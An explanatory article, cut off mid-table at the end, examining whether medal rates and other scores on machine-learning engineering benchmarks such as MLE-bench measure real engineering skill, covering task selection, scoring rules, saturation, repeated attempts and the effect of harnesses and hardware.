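# Do benchmark scores on machine-learning engineering tasks measure real engineering skill?

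## What these benchmarks ask and what a score claims

Machine-learning engineering is the work of preparing data, writing training code, running experiments and delivering a model that performs well. Researchers measure how much of this work an AI agent can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of grading. An agent here is a language model that can run code and act over many steps without human intervention. A harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that prompts the model, runs its code and organises its attempts. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task.

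Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website where companies and research groups post prediction problems, often with prize money, and anyone may compete for a place on a public ranking. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. In October 2024, the best agent did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of them. By late 2026, at least three systems had passed 70%. Whether these figures measure engineering skill depends on what the tasks contain and how much a reader has to assume to infer skill from a percentage.

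### What the job holds and what a task keeps

Suppose an online shop asks an engineer to reduce returns. She first finds out what the shop would do with a prediction, since warning a customer about sizes and refusing a sale require different models. The order records are in one database and the reasons for returns are in another, with half the reasons missing. She also has to settle on a measure of success that the managers will accept. Only after that can she clean the data, write the training code, run experiments and look for the bug that makes her early results look too good. The model then has to run on the shop's servers, produce predictions quickly and keep working when the shop starts selling shoes, and someone has to monitor it in case it stops working.

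A benchmark task usually keeps only the middle of that story. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their competitions have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and clear metrics, whereas in real AI research and development, working out the data and the metric is often part of the problem. They included a competition only if its description left out nothing crucial, it needed no data from outside Kaggle, its training and test data had the same statistical make-up, and the answer fitted into a CSV file, a plain table of predictions. These rules make automatic grading possible, but they also remove the framing of the problem, the search for data, and the story's shoes and servers.

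The agent still has a good deal of work to do. It may have to prepare a large collection of images or recordings, manage a training script that runs for hours, and find out why a model performs badly.

### How MLE-bench sets its tasks

Chan and colleagues started from the 5,673 completed competitions in a public catalogue of Kaggle data. They dropped those hosted by community members, which are vetted less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The final 75 competitions cover 15 types of problem, and at least two engineers from leading AI companies looked at each competition. Developers can practice on seven more competitions to build an agent without fitting it to the test.

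Each competition has a complexity label based on how long the screeners estimated an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 low-complexity competitions would take under two hours, the 38 medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high ones more than ten. Earning a medal may take far longer.

In the standard setup, a run lasts at most 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). The agent gets the competition's description and data and has to save its predictions as a CSV file in a given folder. A tool lets it check the file's format but returns no score. The predictions must come from a separate model that the agent has built, since a language model might otherwise write down memorized answers. The rules also forbid looking up other people's solutions.

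The agent's work is graded on a hidden test set, a group of examples whose correct answers the agent can't see. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private even after a competition ends, so in many cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test data. The new test sets vary widely in size. The one for New York taxi fares has 9,914 rides, drawn from a training file of 55 million. A competition on kidney tissue had only eight public images, and its hidden set has three, so one difficult image can change the grade substantially.

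Running all 75 competitions once takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, so some groups report results on only the 22 low-complexity competitions (the Lite split), and others run the full set just once.

Benchmarks of other kinds keep other pieces of the job:

- Timed research-engineering environments give an agent and a human expert the same starting code and the same clock, and compare the results.
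- Tuning tasks fix the model and the data and leave the agent only hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate.
- In speed-up tasks, such as the 50 problems of KernelBench Level 3 on which *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports, the agent must write GPU code that stays correct and runs faster than a standard library.
- Method-invention tasks call for a new research idea that also works; in *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven research competitions, the best agent tested, which used a Gemini model now well out of date, closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry.
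- Repository tasks, of which Chan and colleagues name ML-Bench as an example, have the agent work inside existing machine-learning code instead of starting from nothing.

### The rise in the headline score

MLE-bench results are usually reported as a medal rate, the share of runs that would have earned at least a bronze medal on the original Kaggle leaderboard. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from the ScienceFlow Team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reprints the official leaderboard beside its own result. A few of the entries show how medal rates changed over two years. All figures are percentages, and the 2024 row is based on more runs than the original 16.9% figure.

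| Date | Agent and main model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| November 2025 | Thesis, GPT-5-Codex | 65.2 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 48.4 |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |

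Famou-Agent 2.0 ranks first on that copy of the official leaderboard, at 64.4%. The higher figures come from the developers' own papers. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% for its system in the standard 24 hours, the same as the earlier AIBuildAI-2, and 76.0% in 48 hours. Disarray, a February 2026 entry, reached 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged using leaked test information, and Chen and colleagues exclude such submissions from their comparison.

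ScienceFlow won 54, 53 and 51 medals in its three runs through the benchmark, and Pro² Agent won 53 in its only 24-hour run, so there is no visible difference between the two. The 76.0% score (57 medals, also from one run) took twice the time. Chen and colleagues treat the table of published systems as context because the entries differ in language model, hardware and running time. The rise from 17% to 70% is far too large to dismiss on these grounds, though part of it may come from better machines and harnesses and part from better models.

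The gains have also been uneven. Between the December 2025 and August 2026 rows, the medal count rose from 127 to 158, out of 225 runs. Of the 31 additional medals, 27 came from the medium competitions, three from the low ones and one from the high ones. No system in ScienceFlow's list scores above 46.7% on the high-complexity group. The 24-hour limit may constrain agents most there, since those tasks tend to be the heaviest, or the agents may run out of ideas. The medal counts fit either explanation. The published breakdowns show that an overall score of 70% does not mean a system is fairly good at everything on the list.

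### From one run to a claim about skill

A medal rate describes results on 75 old competitions. People who cite it usually want to make a broader claim, so they infer a grade from a run, a percentage from many grades, a comparison with people from the percentage, then a claim about new problems, and finally a claim about jobs. Each inference requires a condition that the earlier ones do not establish.

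One of ScienceFlow's tasks, taken from a 2018 competition, is to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. During one run, the agent trained and combined several models, and its error fell from 0.1100 to 0.0597 on validation data, the labelled examples it used to check its progress. The grade, however, comes from the hidden test set. It is sound evidence about the agent's work as long as the agent didn't see any answers early and the grading code works correctly, and neither is guaranteed. For example, ScienceFlow's developers used a repaired version of a speech-recognition task because the original setup had a known fault, but older leaderboard entries keep their results from the faulty setup.

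The score also depends on which file is graded, because an agent that works for a day may produce dozens of candidates. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) separates self-selection, in which the agent chooses a file using its own validation results, from oracle selection, which takes the file with the best score on the hidden test set. An engineer at work has no hidden test scores to choose by, so a claim about engineering skill must be based on scores from self-selected files.

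The score is an average of medal counts, so 54, 53 and 51 medals out of 75 give 70.2%. That average is meaningful only if it includes every failed run and the runs took place under the stated conditions. Even then, it gives the iceberg and taxi-fare tasks equal weight, and that mix isn't based on any employer's needs.

Medals can be used to compare agents with people only if reaching the medal line is the same achievement for both. Chan and colleagues point out that human entrants often had weeks where an agent has a day, but that the agent has newer tools than entrants to the older contests had.

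For a score to support a claim about new problems, the 75 competitions would have to resemble the problems a user will bring next, and the agents' success would have to come from something other than familiarity with these competitions, whose winning solutions have been online for years. Some evidence suggests that this is a large extrapolation. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) gave medical-imaging challenges to agents built on AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, three harnesses that also appear on the MLE-bench leaderboard. Most submissions landed in the 0th percentile, which means that they beat practically none of the human entries. On MLE-bench, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 has a medal rate of 35.1%. These harnesses are a generation older than the ones that pass 70%, so the result doesn't show how the newest systems would do, but it does show that a harness can have a respectable medal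 rate on MLE-bench and still fail almost completely in a neighbouring field.

The claim about jobs raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers name. Suppose a restaurant hires cooks by timing how fast they chop an onion. The times are accurate and repeatable, and the fast choppers really are better with a knife. But the owner still knows little about whether they can plan a menu or keep a kitchen running on a Saturday night, so it would be a mistake to label the times "cooking ability".

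Chan and colleagues introduced MLE-bench as a test of "real-world ML engineering skills such as training models, preparing datasets, and running experiments". The case for those three activities is good, because an agent that follows the rules can hardly produce a medal-winning file without doing all three. Some of the failures also look like engineering failures. In the 2024 runs, for example, agents overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended their runs early. "Real-world" is harder to defend because the selection rules exclude so much real-world work, as Chan and colleagues mostly concede in their list of limitations.

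Chan and colleagues suggest that MLE-bench could serve as a measure of model autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and they name similar policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under these policies, a developer ties its precautions to what its models can do. The concern in this case is that AI systems might speed up AI research itself. A medal rate can directly inform decisions about precautions only if agents handle the untested parts of machine-learning engineering about as well as the tested ones, or if the untested parts matter little. MLE-bench was not built to check either assumption, and a higher medal rate does not make either more likely.

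## How a run is turned into a percentage

When a run ends, the grading code produces one raw result, which may be an error, a ranking score or a running time, depending on the task. An average of seconds and errors would be meaningless, so researchers convert each result to a common scale before they take the mean over tasks. They use several conversion rules, and the choice of rule can change an agent's score by tens of points or change which of two agents ranks higher.

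In the formulas below, J is the raw result, J_base is the result from a weak starting point, and J_ref is the reference result that the researchers chose for comparison, such as an expert's result or a medal threshold.

### Passing a bar

The simplest rule is pass or fail:

score = 1 if J reaches the bar, otherwise 0

The benchmark score is then the share of runs that pass or, in a variant called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes. This rule works for any unit and is easy to explain, but it discards everything about a run except whether it passed. A run that narrowly misses the bar counts the same as one that crashed in its first minute, and a run that barely passes counts the same as one that beats every human entrant.

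Much of the score therefore depends on what counts as success. Across the same set of runs, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 produced a valid file in 82.8%, beat the median human entry in 29.4%, won a medal in 16.9% and won gold in 9.4%. Any of these figures could have been reported as the main score.

### What a medal takes

In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues count a run as a success if it earns any medal. They use Kaggle's medal thresholds, which depend on how many teams entered the competition.

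| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

A 100% medal rate would be extraordinary. In October 2024, Chan and colleagues counted only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. They also write that medal thresholds vary so that a given medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every competition. That is hard to check, and there is some reason to doubt it. In a contest with 50 teams, 20th place earns bronze, so a team has to beat 60% of the field. In the iceberg contest, with 3,330 teams, bronze went down to 333rd place, so a team had to beat 90%. The difference in difficulty may be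 smaller than these percentages suggest if large contests attract many people who submit once and leave. But the thresholds depend only on the number of teams, not on how good the teams were or how hard the problem was.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* has the data for a better check. For ten competitions, it lists the gold threshold beside the score of a perfect submission and that of a do-nothing submission, which might rank the examples at random or predict the same class frequencies every time. From these, one can work out how far along the road from nothing to perfection the gold medal lies:

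position of gold = (gold − do-nothing) / (perfect − do-nothing)

| Competition | Do-nothing | Gold | Perfect | Position of gold | Gold rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena (log loss, lower is better) | 1.096 | 0.984 | 0 | 10% | 13th of 1,688 |
| Detecting Insults (AUC, higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.833 | 1 | 67% | 5th of 50 |
| Tabular May 2022 (AUC, higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.998 | 1 | 99.6% | 12th of 1,152 |

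In the LMSYS competition, entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Their entries were scored by log loss, an error that grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. A perfect score would require predicting every user's preference, which is presumably impossible, so some of the world's best competitors won gold by getting a tenth of the way there. Gold in this competition means extracting a faint signal from noisy data slightly better than 1,600 other teams.

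AUC, the measure in the other two contests, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In Tabular May 2022, almost all the competition takes place above 0.99. During one run in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, the agent refined a standard tree-based model until its AUC stalled at 0.987. At its 30th attempt it switched to a neural network, which eventually reached 0.995. The switch was a real engineering decision and cut the share of misordered pairs from 1.3% to 0.5%, but a gold medal requires 0.18% or less.

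A medal rate counts a success in any contest as one medal, so the percentage doesn't show which contests the medals came from. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran six versions of an agent built on a small model with nine billion parameters. Together they made 18 submissions to each of two contests. Seventeen won gold in Detecting Insults, where gold meant placing in the top five of 50 teams, and none won a medal in Tabular May 2022.

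### Closing a gap

A normalised score keeps the near misses. In its linear form, it's the share of the distance from the starting point to the reference that a run has covered:

score = (J − J_base) / (J_ref − J_base)

The formula also works for error metrics, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* sets J_base to the score of a do-nothing submission and J_ref to the gold threshold, then multiplies the result by 100 and calls it a gold-normalised score. Scores can exceed 100 and are not capped.

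This rule doesn't account for how hard each part of the distance was to cover. On Tabular May 2022, the tree-based model plateaued at 97.7 and the neural network finished at 99.3, so switching to the neural network, the agent's best decision of the run, added 1.6 points. Nearly all the other points came from the routine work of getting any sensible model to train. Raising J_base to the median human entry's score would spread the same results much further apart.

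MLEvolver, the harness that the paper builds from its best components, averages 98.1 on the 22 low-complexity competitions. A reader could take that for near-gold work everywhere, but it won gold in ten of the 22 competitions and no medal at all in six. Part of the explanation is that a small shortfall in points can be a large one in rank, and part may be that a surplus above gold in one competition makes up for a deficit in another. The two rules even disagree about the rival harnesses. AIDE has a higher gold-normalised score than OpenEvolve, while the published medal rates work out at 13 medals for AIDE and 14 for OpenEvolve. (All these figures take each run's best graded attempt, so they can't be set beside the MLE-bench leaderboard.)

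When averaging results in its ten-competition experiments, the paper gives medium-complexity competitions twice the weight of low-complexity ones, on the grounds that they demand more engineering. That is reasonable, but triple the weight would be just as easy to defend.

### Beating people

The percentile puts a run on the human leaderboard and counts the entries below it:

score = entries beaten / all entries

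Percentile scoring has become a common choice for weaker agents, which seldom win medals. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do Kaggle-style research and scored them by percentile, averaged over eight attempts. Their nine-billion-parameter model's average percentile rose from 9.6 to 21.6. Bronze requires beating at least 60% of the field, so a medal count would probably have missed most of that progress.

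Yang and colleagues treat percentiles as comparable across tasks because they always lie between 0 and 1. Percentiles are comparable as ranks, but they discard the size of the score differences behind those ranks. Ko and colleagues give an example from a contest on normalising English text, where an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. In another contest, on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect AUC of 1.0. A submission at 0.99996 ranks behind all of them, at the 87.7th percentile, and wins nothing, although no user of a cactus detector would notice the difference.

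### One agent, three percentages

Suppose an agent enters the three competitions in the table above. The do-nothing and gold scores are real, but the agent's results and leaderboard places are invented.

| Competition | Agent's result | Share of the gap to gold | Entries beaten | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Insults | AUC 0.840 | 102% | 92% | gold |
| Tabular May 2022 | AUC 0.985 | 97% | 30% | none |
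| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | log loss 1.050 | 41% | 20% | none |
| Mean | | 80% | 47% | 33% |

Its developers could truthfully report 80%, 47% or 33%, or 56% if they measured the gap to a perfect score instead of to gold. At 80% it would look like an agent close to gold-medal standard, at 47% like a middling entrant, and at 33% like an agent that usually fails.

Ko and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in real runs. Their model, MLE-World, predicts what a training program will print, so that an agent can compare several programs without running them all. They ran six versions of the agent three times on each of 17 low-complexity MLE-bench tasks, for eight hours per run, and graded the 306 final submissions. Twelve of the tasks never yielded a gold medal, and nine of those yielded no medal at all. Of the 31 golds, 17 came from one task, Detecting Insults, whose leaderboard has 50 teams.

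Golds are so rare elsewhere that single runs decide the ranking. Each version made 51 submissions, so one more gold adds about two percentage points to its gold rate. The basic agent won six golds (11.8%). Fusion, a version that merges ideas from several candidate programs into a new one, won three (5.9%). But Fusion has the higher mean percentile, 47.2 compared with 36.9, and the two tie on the usual MLE-bench measure, medals of any kind, with 11 each.

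Ko and colleagues conclude that the percentile is the better main measure, and they are probably right for agents this far below the medal lines. But the percentile counts an invalid submission as zero, and the basic agent had 11 of those to Fusion's two. Among valid submissions alone, the mean is 47.0 for the basic agent and 49.1 for Fusion, so most of Fusion's ten-point lead comes from producing a usable file more often. That is a real engineering skill, but it is different from building better models, and the percentile combines the two.

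### Scales that depend on the other contestants

Some researchers have no human leaderboard or don't want to use one, and set the scale by the models they happen to test. In min-max scaling, the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

score = (J − J_worst) / (J_best − J_worst)

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses this rule to compare ten open models on four competitions with tabular data, and notes that the scores are relative to the range of results in each setting. The rule preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between models, which a ranking would lose, but discards their absolute sizes. In one contest, the models' median errors clustered near 0.0562, many within a few ten-thousandths of one another. When no model does much worse than the rest, the rule stretches such small differences over the entire scale. A single bad result compresses the differences among the other models. In a contest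 on bank customers, the best model reached an AUC of 0.928 and one model reached only 0.813, so any model at 0.920 gets at least 0.93 out of 1. Removing the worst model would change the scores between the best and the worst without any new runs. A min-max score of 0.9 therefore depends on the other models in the table and can't be interpreted without them.

### When the scoring runs out before the tasks do

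A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. Developers usually respond with harder tasks, but Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of the problem comes from the scoring. They rescored the released runs of eight benchmarks and counted how many tiers the top ten agents fall into. They go down the ranking and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. Their statistical test keeps the chance of any false split at 5%.

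Pass/fail grading is too coarse to rank the leaders on three of the eight benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) and OSWorld-Verified (tasks on a desktop computer). No two neighbours in any of their top tens differ significantly. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents lie within 3.6 points and form a single tier, yet together they solve 91% of the tasks, so they fail on different tasks. Errors in the tests are also larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents. A stricter set of tests rejects 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while neighbours in the top 30 typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Regrading with the stricter tests reverses 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reverses about as many, which suggests the order of neighbours was already noise.

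The remaining five benchmarks release a continuous result for each run, so Dong and colleagues could compare three scoring rules on the same runs: a pass/fail bar, partial credit that stops at the reference, and graded credit that continues beyond it. Each entry below is the number of tiers among the top ten agents (seven for SWE-fficiency), and more tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it |
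|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

ALE-Bench is the clearest case. Its 40 contests ask for programs that find good solutions to optimisation problems, and its official score, the mean contest performance, separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten merged into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant, some narrowly and some by a great deal, but each scored 1 under pass-or-fail grading. Adding partial credit below the median didn't separate the top models, since they hardly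 ever scored below it, but adding credit above it restored the three tiers. With only 40 tasks, we can safely claim only that there are at least two tiers.

A continuous score does not guarantee a finer ranking. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, which is dominated by failed tasks. It puts all seven models in one tier, while a simple pass/fail threshold separates them into four.

#### Why a higher bar only moves the problem

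Raising the bar can separate models that all clear it, but it can also leave most other models tied at zero. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench by splitting the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. When they raised the bar from the median human's result to the winner's result in each contest, the later top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones scored zero on every task. The later top ten tied again when the bar was tuned to separate the earlier models, and also when each task had its own bar, set where half the earlier models passed.

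Each threshold separates agents whose ability is close to it, so raising it separates strong agents better and weaker agents less well. Using six thresholds per task, with a point for each one reached, separated the leaders of both groups. Graded credit extends this by placing a threshold at every possible result.

The test is limited because it uses one benchmark, relies on reconstructed release dates for 63 of the later models, and keeps the tasks fixed, whereas a new version of a benchmark normally adds tasks as well. On the 32 later models with verifiable dates, scoring against the median-human bar still produced one tier and graded credit still produced three.

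#### The exception of MLE-bench

On MLE-bench itself, graded credit does not help. Dong and colleagues re-scored 27 agents on 74 of the 75 tasks. The medal bar separates the top ten into four tiers and graded credit into three. They also compute an index of saturation:

S = exp(−R²)

R is the average gap between the first and fifth agents, divided by the spread of their task-by-task differences and multiplied by the fourth root of the number of tasks. S is near 0 when the top five are clearly separated and near 1 when their differences are within noise. It is 0.10 with medals and 0.73 with graded credit. Kaggle's metrics produce a few extreme results. How extreme they are has no effect on medals, but graded credit counts them in proportion to their size, so they outweigh the steadier differences between agents.

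Ko and colleagues found medals too crude to rank their agents, but their result and this one both fit the ALE-Bench experiment. Ko's agents ran on a small model and mostly finished far below the medal lines. Medals rank agents best when their abilities fall on both sides of those lines, as they do for the agents that Dong and colleagues re-scored. So the medal rate is still a usable way to rank strong agents, despite its odd thresholds, but it may not remain one. ScienceFlow already wins medals in 80.3% of its runs on the low-complexity competitions, so the medal rate could stop separating strong agents there first.

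#### What a pass leaves out

Dong and colleagues also examined how much pass/fail grading can hide. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time and compares it with a limit, but doesn't report the measurement. They found 18 such tasks among the benchmark's 89, changed the tests for 13 of them to print the measurement, and ran four models three times on each. Three of the models tied under pass/fail grading. Those three passed every run of a portfolio-optimisation task, but one had a median speedup of 10.9-fold and the other two had 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution. On a task about recovering a neural network, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Three trials are too few to rank the models overall, and the differences on single tasks are firmer evidence.

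The score leaves out cost in the same way. Six top agents tie on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the amount of text they process in a typical run varies sevenfold. For the four with list prices, the median run costs between $0.44 and $2.47. An engineer who spent five times as much as a colleague for the same result would be criticised for it. Dong and colleagues propose reporting cost separately, because a combined score requires a rate for trading quality against money, and on ALE-Bench changing that rate reverses the order of nearly all neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

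### Why a logarithm

For quantities such as running time, Dong and colleagues recommend a graded score built on a logarithm, and they derive it from two demands.

The score should not depend on the unit. A program shouldn't gain or lose points because someone recorded its time in minutes instead of seconds, so the score can depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base. Credit should also add up when improvements multiply. If one change makes a program x times as fast and another makes it y times as fast again, the credit for both together should be the sum of the credits for each, so that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Choosing k so that the reference scores exactly 1 gives

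score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and an expert gets it down to 20, a fourfold speedup. An agent that reaches 40 seconds scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Halving the time again, to 20 seconds, adds another 0.5 and matches the expert's score of 1. At 5 seconds the agent scores 2. The linear rule, applied to the speedups, would give 0.33 at 40 seconds and 5 at 5 seconds.

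That runaway growth is the main argument against the linear rule here. On ALE-Bench, where the raw scores on one problem span four orders of magnitude, 79% of the total linear score comes from the top 5% of tasks, compared with 11% under the logarithm. But the logarithm has a weakness of its own when the reference is barely better than the starting point, since the denominator is then close to zero. SWE-fficiency contains a task on which the expert's speedup was 1.001, and that task alone would hold a third of the score. Dong and colleagues therefore set negative scores to 0 and clip the rest at 3:

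score = min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

A run that fails the correctness check gets 0, whatever its speed. The clip ignores any gain beyond three times the reference's, measured on a log scale, so in the example a run faster than 1.25 seconds scores the same as one that takes 1.25 seconds. The paper describes the number 3 as a convention, and the clip affects only 4% of ALE-Bench runs.

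The derivation is sound, but it depends on the premise that credit should add up. A company that pays for computing by the second might reasonably value the first halving of an 80-second runtime twice as highly as the second, because it saves 40 seconds rather than 20. The formula also doesn't suit most Kaggle metrics. Ratios of AUCs or correlations mean little, because a random guess already gets an AUC of 0.5 and a correlation can be negative. For these metrics, Dong and colleagues instead use the linear score with the same floor and clip, which is the graded credit that did worse than medals on MLE-bench.

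### Reading "X% of the benchmark"

A sentence such as "the agent scores 70%" can be a statement about tasks, about distance or about people.

A score of 70% can mean that the agent reached a set threshold on seven tasks out of ten, as with ScienceFlow's medal rate of 70.2%. This kind of score doesn't show how far the agent exceeded the threshold, or whether it narrowly missed or crashed on the other tasks. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know where the threshold was set.

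If a score of 70% is a share of a gap, the agent covered on average 70% of the distance between two results that the researchers chose. It may have finished the job in most cases and failed in the rest, or it may have come up short every time. A gold-normalised score of 99.3 in Tabular May 2022 still fell short of gold. The reader needs to know both of the chosen results, and the lower one deserves as much suspicion as the upper one, because a very weak starting point makes every agent look good.

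If 70% is a share of people beaten, the agent did better than 70% of the entries on a typical leaderboard, which is different from winning medals in 70% of competitions. Imagine an agent that beats exactly 70% of the entries in each of the ten competitions in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. It would win medals only in the four competitions with fewer than 250 teams, so its medal rate would be 40%. The rate would still be 40% if the agent beat 61% of the entries in each competition, but it would rise to 100% if the agent beat 91%.

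## What retries, tools and chance add to a score

A medal rate measures a language model together with the setup it runs in. The same model can score very differently with another harness, a faster machine, more hours or more attempts. Measuring what one part contributes requires changing that part while holding the rest fixed.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) did this with a harness that runs up to eight agents at once, each with its own GPU, and has them build new programs from the better earlier ones. They ran each version three times on 30 MLE-bench competitions. The full system, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs, won medals in 57.8% of its runs after 24 hours. Each row below changes one thing about this setup.

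| Change | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of 3.0 | 72.2% |
| 72 hours instead of 24 | 61.1% |
| 3 hours instead of 24 | 38.9% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.1% |
| Agents start afresh instead of building on earlier programs | 45.9% |
| Agents measure their own validation scores | 46.5% |
| The model writes each program in one reply and can't run code as it works | 52.2% |

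The newer model added 14 points and the seven extra GPUs added 17. Each rate has a standard error of about five points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. MLEvolve, a rival harness, won medals in 57.8% of its runs with Gemini 3.0 Pro on one GPU. AIRA2 needed eight GPUs to reach the same rate, a difference the scores alone don't show. On one GPU, AIRA2 won medals in only 41.1% of its runs, though it was at a disadvantage because it set aside a fifth of the training data for checking.

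Extra computing power helps an agent only if the agent uses it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on different hardware. Its medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and they found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours increased the medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%.

### What another attempt is worth

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, can be estimated from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. The estimate asks how often a random draw of k runs would contain only failures:

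pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent enters a competition six times and wins a medal twice. Four of the six runs are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 4/6, or 33%. There are 15 ways to draw two runs, and six of them contain no medal, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/15, or 60%. Pass@3 is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Pass@5 is 100%, but only because there aren't five failures to draw. It's therefore wise to record many more runs than k. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean over all competitions.

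In 2024, o1-preview using the AIDE harness won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%. If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won a medal in 77% of them. The actual figure is less than half that, so the medals must have come repeatedly from the same competitions, while in most of the others the agent won none even with eight attempts.

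Pass@k also favours erratic agents. Suppose one agent wins a medal in exactly one of its six runs in every competition, while another wins in all six runs in a sixth of the competitions and never wins in the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 17%. With three attempts, the first agent's score rises to 50% and the second's stays at 17%, although an employer could plan around the second agent much more easily. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task only if all k runs succeed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits it to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents. On pass^2, the first agent scores zero and the second still scores 17%.

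### What the harness adds

In 2024 the harness could matter more than the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of runs with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. Switching from MLAB to AIDE multiplied GPT-4o's score by eleven, whereas replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE only doubled it. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions and keeps prompting the model to improve its score until time runs out or the model has produced 500 candidates. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose harnesses, and their runs often ended early, sometimes within minutes.

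*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, by Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, tests whether this still holds for much stronger models. In each comparison, every harness had the same language model, one A100 GPU and the same time limit, usually 24 hours. The researchers used up to 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium complexity, and repaired four faulty ones before comparing published harnesses.

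They first compared two ways of using a model to produce a single solution. In one, the model reads a summary of the data and replies with a complete program. The harness runs the program and sends back any error messages. In the other, the model can open files, run code and debug in its own session. Letting the model run code had a larger effect than anything else they tested.

Next they tested four search rules for linking such sessions. The agent could continue from its latest solution, continue from its best one, balance promising solutions against neglected ones, or start afresh each time and keep the best result (best-of-N). No rule was significantly better than another. They then removed the search program and let the agent decide what to try in a single 24-hour session. This minimal harness, Malena, won medals in 59.4% of runs on 29 competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more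 than the search rules.

Teams didn't help either. On 14 harder competitions, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs when working alone, 45.2% when it could delegate work to helper agents, and 52.4% when three copies worked independently. Neither drop was significant. Three copies that could message one another won medals in 33.3% of runs, which is significantly worse than Malena alone. The three copies shared one machine, so the experiment does not test what a team could do with three machines.

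Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses on all 30 competitions. The table gives medal rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals treat the 30 competitions as fixed, so they account for chance in the runs but not in the choice of competitions.

| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
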